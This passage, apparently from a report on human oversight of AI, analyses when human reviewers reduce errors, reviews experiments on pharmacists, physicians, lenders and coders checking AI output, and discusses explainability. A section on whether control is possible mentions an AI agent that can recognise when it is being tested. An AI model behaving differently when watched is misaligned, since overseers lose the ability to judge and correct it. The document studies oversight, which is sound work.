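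A hospital therefore needs to know its reviewers' actual rates. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a test in which overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers detect bad outputs and override them accurately. They warn that results from one setting may not apply in another. Experiments have measured such rates for several kinds of task, but the hospital has to measure its own pharmacists' rates with the system they use.

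### When a miss costs more than a false override

In a critical domain, a missed error may be far worse than a false override, but so far every error has counted the same. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* gives the example of software that checks pills, where a false alarm may cause a minor disruption but a miss could lead to a dispensing error. On the hospital's lists, the system might miss a dangerous overdose, while most of the pharmacist's false overrides might swap a suitable painkiller for a slightly weaker one.

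If a miss does k times as much harm as a false override, the break-even rate becomes f / (kh + f). With k = 10, it drops from 4.8% to about 0.5%, so the pharmacist's review reduces total harm for a system that errs 2% of the time. If each false override counts as one unit of harm, the review cuts the total from 2,000 units to 1,094, even though it raises the number of wrong lists from 200 to 374.

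The harm a missed error would cause also affects which threshold the pharmacist should use. The table uses signal detection theory, with her sensitivity held constant and an assumed system error rate of 2%.

| Her threshold | Wrong lists corrected | Correct lists spoiled | Errors missed | Errors introduced | Total errors | Harm if a miss counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 0% | 200 | 0 | 200 | 2,000 |
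| High | 22.5% | 0.19% | 155 | 19 | 174 | 1,569 |
| As in the example | 60% | 3% | 80 | 294 | 374 | 1,094 |
| Low | 85% | 13.6% | 30 | 1,333 | 1,363 | 1,633 |

If all errors count the same, she should override only when she is almost certain. That removes 26 of the 200 errors, and no other threshold does much better. If misses count ten times as much, the threshold in the example is close to the best she can do. A lower threshold would catch more overdoses, but she would wrongly change so many correct lists that patients would be worse off.

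The factor of ten is a judgment about harm, and a hospital could get it wrong. A false override that takes a patient off a drug that prevents strokes may do as much harm as a miss. The hospital should estimate the harm separately for each kind of change the pharmacist makes.

### The limits of reviewing time

Reviewing 10,000 lists at five minutes each takes about 833 hours. If that many lists arrive every month and a pharmacist can spend 140 hours a month on review, the hospital needs six pharmacists. For a system that errs 10% of the time, their work removes 330 errors, or one for every two and a half hours of review. This is worth doing if an average wrong list costs the hospital and its patients more than two and a half hours of a pharmacist's time, which seems likely. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a similar general rule that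 review is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of an error by more than c / L, where c is the cost of the review and L is the cost of an error.

If the number of lists doubles and the hospital hires nobody, the pharmacists could review half of the lists and release the rest unchecked. At a 10% error rate, patients would then receive 1,670 wrong lists out of 20,000. Or the pharmacists could review every list, spending two and a half minutes on each. That is better only if they still correct at least 43.5% of the wrong lists at that speed and don't spoil more of the correct ones.

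In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) gives the share of outputs that an organisation can check as m + (1 − m) × V / (κG), capped at 100%. Here m is the share of checking that a machine can do at any volume, V is the staff's capacity, G is the number of outputs and κ is the work each one needs. If m is 20% and the staff can cover half of the human workload, the organisation can check 60% of its outputs. If volume then doubles, the share falls to 40%. As volume keeps growing, the share can stay at 100% only if machines can do all the checking.

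*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity doesn't grow just because AI agents can produce more code. A more accurate system may not solve the problem, because greater accuracy can increase the number of outputs, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues. It also argues that if a person must answer for the result, using a second AI system to check the first still leaves someone to verify the second system's work. Better tools can help, though. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who reviewed court cases with an AI assistant were more accurate and 24% to 34% faster. A saving of a third would cut the hospital's 833 hours to about 550, but if the number of lists doubled, the pharmacists would need about 1,100 hours even with that saving.

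*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how long a sensible reviewer should spend on each draft. The reviewer keeps looking until the chance that an error remains is too small to justify another minute. If an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to fix, and missing it is as bad as losing 600 minutes, the reviewer should stop once that chance falls below about 0.85%. The model therefore predicts that a better system makes the work faster but no safer, until the system is so good that it needs no checking. It assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct draft, so it overstates the benefit of review when errors are rare.

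A reviewer who overestimates the system's reliability will look efficient. In Lijo's model, if the system errs more than about 8.5% of the time and the reviewer believes it errs a tenth as often as it does, she saves about 12 minutes a draft. But once others have dealt with the extra errors, each draft takes 33.5 minutes more in total than it would have with proper checking. When Lijo told an AI reviewer that the drafts were ten times more reliable than they were, it checked less and let more errors through. This test doesn't show whether people respond the same way.

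The hospital would also need evidence before dropping review. By the statistical rule Lijo uses, it would have to check about 600 lists and find no errors to be 95% confident that the system errs less than 0.5% of the time.

### When checking is easier than producing

Reviewing time matters less if checking an answer takes far less work than finding it. A mathematician may spend years looking for a proof, but if she writes it in a formal language, a small program can check every step in seconds. The check doesn't depend on how she found the proof, so it works just as well on a proof from an opaque system. A laboratory test can likewise check a proposed enzyme regardless of how it was found, if the test measures the property people care about.

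The medicines list falls between these and harder cases. A program can check it against the patient's recorded allergies and a table of maximum doses. Noticing that the system has left out a medicine is much harder, because the pharmacist has to read the patient's records as if she were writing the list herself. If she does that for every patient, the system saves her little time.

A long-term prognosis is harder still. Suppose an AI system predicts that a patient's cancer will return within five years. Her doctor can't look up the answer and has to make a separate prognosis, which may be no better than the system's. Waiting doesn't fully solve the problem, because if the prediction leads to stronger treatment and the cancer stays away, nobody can tell whether the prediction was wrong or the treatment worked. Sometimes there is no agreed answer. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness,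 which has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once.

Even when good tests exist, reviewers have to run the right ones. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), people overseeing a coding agent in one experiment confidently missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks not designed to find them. Lijo's model suggests that making outputs easier to check, such as by linking each medicine to the record it came from, reduces both the errors that get through and the total time lost, whereas greater accuracy mainly saves time.

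### Why a second reviewer may not help

A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If two pharmacists each correct 60% of the wrong lists and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 16%, or 32 of the original 200 instead of 80. But their misses are probably related if they have had the same training and see the same screen. Suppose that 60 of the 200 errors are omissions that nobody can spot without opening the patient's records, and that neither pharmacist opens them. If each still catches 120 errors and their other misses are unrelated, together they miss about 63, so the second pharmacist doubles the reviewing time and catches about 17 more errors.

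The result also depends on what happens when the two pharmacists disagree. If their mistakes are unrelated and either can override a list, they miss 32 errors and spoil 579 correct lists, for a total of 611 errors. If both must agree before changing anything, they miss 128 errors but spoil only about 9 correct lists, for a total of 137, which is fewer than with one pharmacist or no review. But if a miss counts ten times as much as a spoiled list, letting either override does less harm (899 units against 1,289). A hospital that adds a second reviewer without choosing a rule for disagreements could easily make things worse.

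Adding a different kind of check may help more than repeating the same kind. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated payment reviews in SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. When staff reviewed only the cases the AI system flagged, only 21 jurisdictions met their target for payment errors, even if the system found every error of the kinds it could detect. When staff also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, 25 jurisdictions met the target, even with an AI system that detected fewer of those errors. Ordinary review could find kinds of error that the AI system never flagged. The hospital could apply the same idea by having the second pharmacist ask patients what they take at home instead of rereading the list.

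### Is control impossible in principle?

Some computer scientists argue that no amount of checking could give people full control of advanced AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, the best-known of them, bases his argument in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) and related work partly on formal results about what any procedure can verify or predict.

One argument of this kind uses the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. A checker that could tell whether any program would ever cause harm could be used to solve this problem. If a harmful action were added as the last step of a harmless program, the new program would cause harm if and only if the original finished. Checking the new program for harm would therefore reveal whether the original stops, so no such checker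 can exist. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues made an argument like this in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021).

The proof is valid, but it rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for every possible program, with no limit on memory or running time. A hospital can use a stricter and simpler checker that rejects anything it can't confirm is safe. Such a checker will reject some safe programs, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. And the pharmacist is checking a short list of medicines, not predicting everything a program might do.

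Yampolskiy also argues that people can't predict the decisions of a smarter system, since anyone who could would be just as smart. This rules out control only if control requires predicting each decision. A chess player can't predict a stronger program's next move, but she can be sure it will be legal if other software rejects illegal moves. Yampolskiy also considers an AI system that is given the order "Disobey!" The system can't obey without disobeying, so no system can follow every possible order. But the same is true of a human employee, and it rules out control only if control requires following every order, even contradictory ones.

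These arguments do not rule out adequate control of a bounded task. The hospital can restrict the system to listed medicines and doses, prevent it from sending prescriptions itself, and set a limit on how many lists may be wrong. It can then check a sample to estimate whether errors are within that limit. The estimate holds only while the patients and the system stay much the same, and it does not guarantee that every future list will be safe. The hospital also has to test the system and its review together, because the pharmacist's 2% example shows that reviewing even a bounded task can do more harm than good.

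The arguments are more worrying for an AI agent that can write and run its own programs across many computer systems. Nobody can list everything it might do, and its past behaviour is a weaker guide to its next action, especially if it can recognise when people are testing it. Yampolskiy could reply that people will want to use the most capable systems this way. The agent's developers couldn't answer his arguments by pointing to the limits of its task, although the arguments don't prove that it would be uncontrollable in practice.

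## Experiments on people who review AI output

The pharmacist who corrects 60% of the wrong medicine lists and introduces errors into 3% of the correct ones is hypothetical, and real reviewers may do better or worse. Experimenters can measure both rates because they know which outputs are wrong and the participants don't. Many experiments have also tested, more broadly, whether people and an AI system do better together than either does alone.

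### People and AI systems, together and alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. They searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, found 5,126 papers, and kept the 74 that had measured people alone, the AI system alone and the two together. To combine results in different units, they used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

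People with an AI system did better than people without one (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, an organisation that cared only about the performance these experiments measured would have done better to use just the stronger of the two.

The average combines two opposite results. In experiments where people were better than the AI system, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). Where the AI system was better, the two together did worse than the system alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study by Cabrera and colleagues, who gave people the same interface and an equally accurate AI system for different tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the system 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting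 fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the system 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, human review is least useful when an AI system outperforms an organisation's staff, which is also when the organisation has most reason to buy it.

The losses were in tasks where people chose between set options (g = −0.27), as most reviewers of AI output do. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after receiving the system's input. Only three experiments divided the work between person and machine in advance, too few to show whether that works better.

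The −0.23 figure is not a reliable forecast for any one hospital's wards, because results varied enormously between experiments and chance explains very little of the variation. The scores also measure average performance, so they can't show whether a reviewer is worth having because she prevents a rare disaster or because patients want someone who can answer for the decision.

### Doctors who see wrong advice

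In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what reviewers do when the advice is wrong. They tested 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician first answered each of 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that uses a language model to search guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The physician judged whether the cited sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

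The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one did worse. In the 48 cases where a physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 31 times (64.6%), so they were not simply deferring to CORA.

However, the same counts look less favourable if we treat the physicians as reviewers of CORA. They imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%), so the physicians would have scored higher than their 82.6% by copying every answer. When CORA was wrong, they ended with the right answer in 31 of 92 cases (34%). When CORA was right, they ended with a wrong answer in 67 of 644 (10%). Both rates are worse than those assumed for the pharmacist. By the break-even formula, reviewers with these rates reduce errors only if the system is wrong more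 than about 24% of the time, and CORA was wrong 12.5% of the time.

In all 31 cases where physicians reached the right answer despite wrong advice from CORA, they had known the right answer before they saw CORA's. In the other 44 cases where CORA was wrong, the physician had also started out wrong, and none ended with the right answer. Reading CORA's answer and its sources did not help anyone discover an error they couldn't have avoided alone. Review by these physicians therefore served more as a second opinion than as a check on CORA, and a second opinion is limited by the reviewer's own knowledge.

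Physicians gave up right answers more often when they thought CORA's sources supported its wrong one. They kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive sources at random, so some of this gap may come from questions where both the answer and the sources were hard to judge. Every physician also answered alone before seeing the advice, so there was no comparison group to show how many would have changed their answers on a second look without it.

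*AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on second opinions from language models, describes a randomised experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases with AI recommendations. Systematically biased recommendations lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations of the recommendations didn't eliminate the effect. Because the experiment assigned the biased recommendations at random, they must have caused the drop in accuracy.

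The randomised trials of useful advice are more encouraging, though they fit the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also describes, the AI system gave either the first opinion or the second. Doctors made better diagnoses under both arrangements than with conventional resources, but they did not automatically do better than the system alone. An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 performed strongly by itself.

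### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

CORA's errors were unintentional, and nobody told the physicians where to expect them. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, by contrast, warned reviewers that the system might discriminate before testing them. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the three-stage experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

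First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also played a game in which they received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay. The researchers then trained AI models to predict from an applicant's details who would do well. One version used age, education, income and an interview score. The other also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans.

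Finally, 1,411 professionals in hiring and banking chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Those in hiring tried to pick the person who would solve more sums, and those in banking the person who would repay more. Each earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers randomly assigned 460 to work without AI, 474 to receive advice from the fair version and 477 to receive advice from the discriminatory one. They told each group with AI whether its version took gender and nationality into account, and warned the group with the discriminatory version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

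The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very much. Even when the AI's grades for two applicants were furthest apart, the professionals chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. The 55% figure doesn't show how many professionals ignored the advice, because someone who ignores it will still agree with it about half the time. The advice did have some influence, since a better grade raised an applicant's chances of being chosen after the researchers allowed for the applicant's other characteristics.

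The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), shows that ignoring the advice led to worse results. The table gives the average repayment on a loan of 100 units and the average number of sums the hired person solved.

| Task and AI version | Professionals without AI | Professionals with AI | If they had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, discriminatory | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 |
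| Lending, fair | 109.1 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Hiring, discriminatory | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Hiring, fair | 59.1 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance, and access to AI didn't improve their choices. The last column probably overstates the AI's performance, because the models were trained on these same applicants and the researchers didn't test them on new ones.

Although the professionals resisted most of the advice, the AI's discrimination still affected some of their choices. Those without AI tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared. With the discriminatory AI, according to the conference paper, it turned into discrimination against women. One passage of the full report gives a more cautious account of gender, describing both versions of the AI as reducing an existing disadvantage for men, with a reversal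 among male professionals. The effect on nationality is clearer. The discriminatory AI made professionals less likely to choose Italians, and the fair AI did not remove German professionals' preference for Germans.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from machines, rather than automation bias, a tendency to accept it too readily. But frequent overriding is useful only if reviewers override the right outputs. In signal detection terms, these professionals had a low threshold for overriding and little sensitivity. They overrode so often that they lost the benefit of good advice, but not selectively enough to keep the bias out.

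The professionals also had little insight into how they were using the AI. Those who said they had relied on it followed it no more than the others did. Despite the warning, those given the discriminatory version rated it as fair as the other group rated the fair version. An employer who surveyed its reviewers about their use of an AI system would therefore learn little about whether they were controlling it.

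In interviews afterwards, 13 participants said they saw their role as representing their employer's perspective, and they showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for better guidance on when to override. Sterz and colleagues say an effective overseer must have fitting intentions, and a bank clerk who thinks fairness is someone else's job may lack such intentions even if he has all the power he needs.

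### Checking the work of a coding agent

The hiring and banking professionals saw only a few facts about each applicant, so they could do little to check a recommendation. Programmers can check AI output more thoroughly, because they can read code and run it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded what 36 people did when an AI agent wrote code for them.

Each participant completed six short Python programming tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task. For another, it had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail, and for the third, it had a silent defect that the checks didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

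In one task, the program was supposed to total a member's charges, and its silent defect was that it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). After 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5.

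Reviewers went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks with silent defects, but in 23 of these they did only generic things, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 tasks they produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of those they looked at the evidence but didn't realise what it meant, and in another four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. A manager who counted clicks, tests or messages would have judged most of these reviews thorough.

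Participants did not check more often in the second round, but they recognised the defect in 54.3% of tasks, up from 30.6%. Between the rounds, the researchers had shown them how their first three solutions performed. The improvement may have come from that feedback, from practice, or from suspicion that the tasks contained traps, which one participant mentioned. Since everyone received the feedback, the experiment can't separate these causes.

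A visible failure may also have made participants more attentive, but only briefly. When the silent defect came immediately after a task with failed checks, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came in between, they resolved it in 1 of 11 (9.1%). The 9.1% figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, from 8% resolved in the hardest to 75% in the easiest. The gap remained after an adjustment for difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. Across all sequences, participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure (38.9% and 40%). If the effect is real, reviewers of reliable systems would spend nearly all their time in the less attentive state.

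Programming skill was a better predictor of success. The six beginners resolved 16.7% of the silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1% and the seven advanced ones 57.1%. Experience of using AI agents made no measurable difference. This fits the results from the dermatologists, who were protected from the AI's errors by their own knowledge of the correct answer. It also suggests that training people to use an AI system is a poor substitute for teaching them the subject they are checking.

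Participants who caught a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the code. Even so, an organisation that bases its quota on how long reviews usually take may be relying largely on reviews that missed something.

### Effort, money and attitude

Whereas Dissanayake and colleagues let participants decide how closely to look, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, varied how much effort a correction required. They recruited 2,784 US participants online to check carbon dioxide emissions figures taken from tables in company reports. The participants believed that an AI system had suggested each figure, but the researchers had staged the suggestions to control which were wrong.

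For each participant, the experiment randomly varied whether the first three of the ten suggestions were right or wrong, whether flagging an error also required correcting it, and whether accurate work earned a bonus. Requiring corrections made participants engage less and accept more wrong suggestions. The bonus had no consistent effect.

This directly supports the worry, raised at the workshop that idw reported on, that objecting takes more effort than agreeing. The extra work in this experiment made a difference even though it was trivial compared with writing up a reason for overriding a sepsis alarm. An organisation that requires staff to justify every override, but not every acceptance, should expect fewer overrides, whether or not they are warranted. Paying for accuracy didn't reliably help, so it may be better to make objecting easier, for example by letting a reviewer flag an output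 for someone else to correct.

Beck and colleagues found that participants' attitudes towards AI were the best predictor of their performance. The researchers had asked about these attitudes a week before the task, so the task can't have shaped the answers. Sceptical participants caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while those who favoured automation tended to rely on it too much.

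Recruiting sceptics as reviewers might not improve the results. The researchers measured scepticism but didn't assign it, so it may go together with other traits that help, such as carefulness. When errors are rare, a sceptic could also introduce more errors than she corrects, as the pharmacist did.

### Feedback, practice and deciding first

The poor average in the 2024 meta-analysis may partly reflect the experiments' design. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 studies and recorded what chance participants had to learn. The typical study consisted of one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies included any conditions with such feedback.

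People and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone in studies with feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly worse in studies without it (g = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap between studies with and without feedback was larger when the AI system also explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it), but the 0.30 figure is uncertain and rests on only 24 results.

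If feedback causes all of that difference, its benefit is about as large as the advantage people gained from having AI over working alone. But no study in the set deliberately varied feedback. Berger and colleagues say their evidence is correlational and call for experiments that do so. Studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks, though the direction of the result stayed the same when the researchers controlled for each of the other factors in the meta-analysis in turn.

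Feedback is also often slow or missing in practice, whereas an experiment can show the right answer a second later. A radiologist who accepts an AI's wrong "benign" reading may not learn of the mistake for years, and a bank never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that late or noisy feedback obstructs learning. A hospital could create its own feedback by mixing in old cases with known outcomes, which would also let it measure each reviewer's error rates. It would have to choose these cases carefully, since a reviewer who learns from errors that are unusually easy to spot may become overconfident about hard ones.

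Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Dissanayake and colleagues call this a cognitive forcing function, a measure that pushes people to think about a problem before or while they receive AI assistance, and cite research by Zana Buçinca and colleagues finding that such measures can reduce overreliance. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered first, so the study couldn't measure how much the order contributed. Everett and colleagues' trial compared answering before seeing the AI's answer with answering after, and doctors improved with both. Deciding first also takes up nearly all the time the system was supposed to save the reviewer, so it suits a few serious cases better than 10,000 medicine lists.

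Some evidence also supports training. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Rieger and colleagues in which explaining an AI system's weaknesses to people improved their joint performance on a control task. According to the weaker version of the argument about opacity, people need evidence of when the system errs. This kind of training provides that evidence without requiring anyone to follow the system's calculations, but someone has to find the weaknesses first.

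### From the laboratory to the ward

Laboratory tasks differ from real oversight in ways that bias the results in both directions. Errors are far more common in experiments. The coding agent produced defective code in two tasks out of three, and CORA answered one question in eight incorrectly. Researchers need frequent errors to get enough data from a short session, but a reviewer who finds an error every few minutes has a reason to keep looking for more. When a system is wrong once in several hundred outputs, people probably catch a smaller share of its errors than in the laboratory.

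Low stakes may have the opposite effect. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment earned around five euros each, and one of the programmers said he would have checked more carefully if the task had been serious. Nobody had to face a patient or a rejected applicant. A nurse who knows that a mistake could kill someone may be more careful, if her workload allows it. Beck and colleagues' result on bonuses is only weak evidence against this, because losing a small payment is very different from being responsible for a death.

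Many participants in this research are students or people recruited online, whose mistakes may not be typical of trained staff. This limitation doesn't apply to the dermatologists, who answered questions in their own specialty and still abandoned correct answers. It applies partly to the hiring and banking professionals, who had relevant jobs but were asked to predict how many sums a stranger would do in five minutes, a skill their work doesn't teach.

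Jessica Hullman and colleagues, whom Berger and colleagues cite, make the more basic criticism that in some of these experiments even a perfectly rational participant could not have worked out the right answer from the information on the screen. Failure is then not evidence of human bias, and researchers who blame automation bias or algorithm aversion have misdiagnosed it. The criticism is fair, and it may well apply to the hiring and lending experiment, where the professionals' own choices were no better than chance. But an organisation can put its reviewers in the same position. A clerk who sees a score and six facts about an applicant, and never learns how earlier applicants turned out, cannot check the score independently and has no evidence of when the system errs. Even a conscientious clerk would fail, and more vigilance would only lead him to override the system at random.

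## Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

If a clerk can't check an AI system's score, the obvious remedy is to show him why the system gave it. People who oversee AI systems ask for this. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 test answers. Afterwards, they said they needed to know more about what the system could do and how it reached its decisions.

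An explanation can be faithful or useful without being both. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". An explanation is useful to a reviewer if it helps her tell right outputs from wrong ones. A printout of every multiplication in the sepsis alarm would be faithful, but no nurse could use it. An invented reason could still help her if it mentioned a blood result that she then looked up and found belonged to another patient.

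In signal detection terms, a useful explanation raises the reviewer's sensitivity, which is her ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. An explanation that only makes her more trusting lowers her threshold for accepting outputs, so she accepts more of both.

### Three ways to explain an output

*Feature attribution* divides an output among the inputs. A common version uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a game among players who had contributed different amounts. Suppose the sepsis alarm used only three facts. A patient has a high temperature, a fast pulse and an order for a blood culture, and her risk score is 64. A patient with ordinary values for all three would score 10, so the method divides the 54-point difference among the three facts. The software runs the network on every combination of the facts, replacing those it leaves out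 with ordinary values.

| Facts taken from this patient | Risk score |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Temperature | 20 |
| Pulse | 16 |
| Culture order | 40 |
| Temperature and pulse | 26 |
| Temperature and culture order | 58 |
| Pulse and culture order | 46 |
| All three | 64 |

The pulse adds 6 points whichever facts are already in. The temperature adds 10 points if it goes in before the culture order, but 18 if it goes in afterwards. There are six possible orders, and the temperature comes first in half of them, so it gets the average, 14. In the same way, the culture order gets 34, the average of 30 and 38. The three shares add up to 54. In general, the share of feature i is

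φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of features, v(S) is the score when only the features in S come from the patient, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. Three features give 8 combinations, but 30 give more than a billion, so programs such as SHAP usually estimate the shares. The shares also depend on what counts as an ordinary value, which somebody has to choose.

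Most of the points in this breakdown come from a doctor's existing suspicion, which would worry a nurse who knew what to look for. But she couldn't tell from the breakdown whether this patient has sepsis, because a healthy patient with the same three readings would get the same one.

*Heat maps* do something similar for images. The most common method in medical imaging is Grad-CAM, which appeared in 20 of the 51 studies reviewed in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026). The last pattern-finding layer of an image network divides the picture into a coarse grid and records how strongly each learned pattern appears in each square. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for "cancer" would rise if each pattern were slightly stronger. It weights the patterns by those numbers, adds them up in each square and colours the squares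 with the highest totals. The map shows the radiologist which part of the breast mattered most to the score, but not what the network found there. A bright patch over a cyst could mean that the network recognised the cyst or that it mistook the cyst for a tumour.

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan if she had earned €300 more a month. Software finds such an explanation by searching for the nearest input that gets a different result, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the changed case. But a decision usually has more than one counterfactual explanation. Suppose the sepsis alarm pages the nurse at a score of 50. It would not have gone off if the patient's temperature had been normal, which would have made the score 46, or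 if nobody had ordered a culture, which would have made it 26. Both explanations are true, but a nurse who saw only the one about temperature would think the alarm was working properly.

### Models that people can read from the start

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that after-the-fact explanations of opaque models must be wrong somewhere. If a simple explanation agreed with the opaque model on every case, it could replace that model. If it agrees on only 90% of cases, a reviewer can't tell whether the case she is reviewing is among the other 10%.

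The argument is strongest against explanations that imitate the model with a simpler one. A counterfactual shows how changing the input changes the original model's output, so it doesn't rely on an imitation, but it describes only one of many possible changes.

Rudin recommends *interpretable models*, whose whole calculation a person can read, such as a short list of rules or a points score. For example, she and her colleagues found that a few rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending and whose formula is a trade secret. She considers the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability largely a myth for data of this kind, where each feature already means something to people.

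A single pixel means nothing to a radiologist, so Rudin's group has built image networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples learned in training. The radiologist can see which training example the network matched to a lump, but she can't follow how it measures resemblance. Nobody has built a fully readable model that answers medical questions in ordinary language as well as a large language model does.

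Rudin disagrees less than it seems with defenders of opaque medical AI such as London. Rudin's proposed rule would forbid an opaque model in certain high-stakes decisions only if an interpretable one performs equally well, while London objects to giving up accuracy, so they can both be right about different tasks. Rudin also suggests a weaker rule, under which anyone who introduces an opaque model must report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. This rule seems hard to object to, since without the comparison a hospital can't know how much accuracy it would give up by using an interpretable model.

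Interpretable models have helped people find faults before anyone relied on the predictions. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a readable model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It treated asthma as lowering the risk because the hospital had sent asthmatic patients to intensive care, where prompt treatment saved many of them. A system that used these predictions to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatic patients home.

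*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated flat prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, and others saw only its estimates. A short formula helped people predict what the model would estimate. But people who saw the formula were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. A readable formula may therefore help an engineer with a week to audit a model far more than it helps a reviewer with two minutes per case.

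### Testing whether explanations are faithful

In an early test of heat maps, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018). This erases what the network has learned, so a map that shows that learning should change completely. Some methods passed, including Grad-CAM, but others produced nearly the same map as before. Those maps mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture, so they looked sensible whatever the network was doing.

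Passing this check is only a minimum requirement, since a map can change with the weights and still leave out much of what mattered. A stricter test is to cover the highlighted region and measure how far the score falls. But an image with a grey square in the middle is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall for that reason even if the covered region mattered little.

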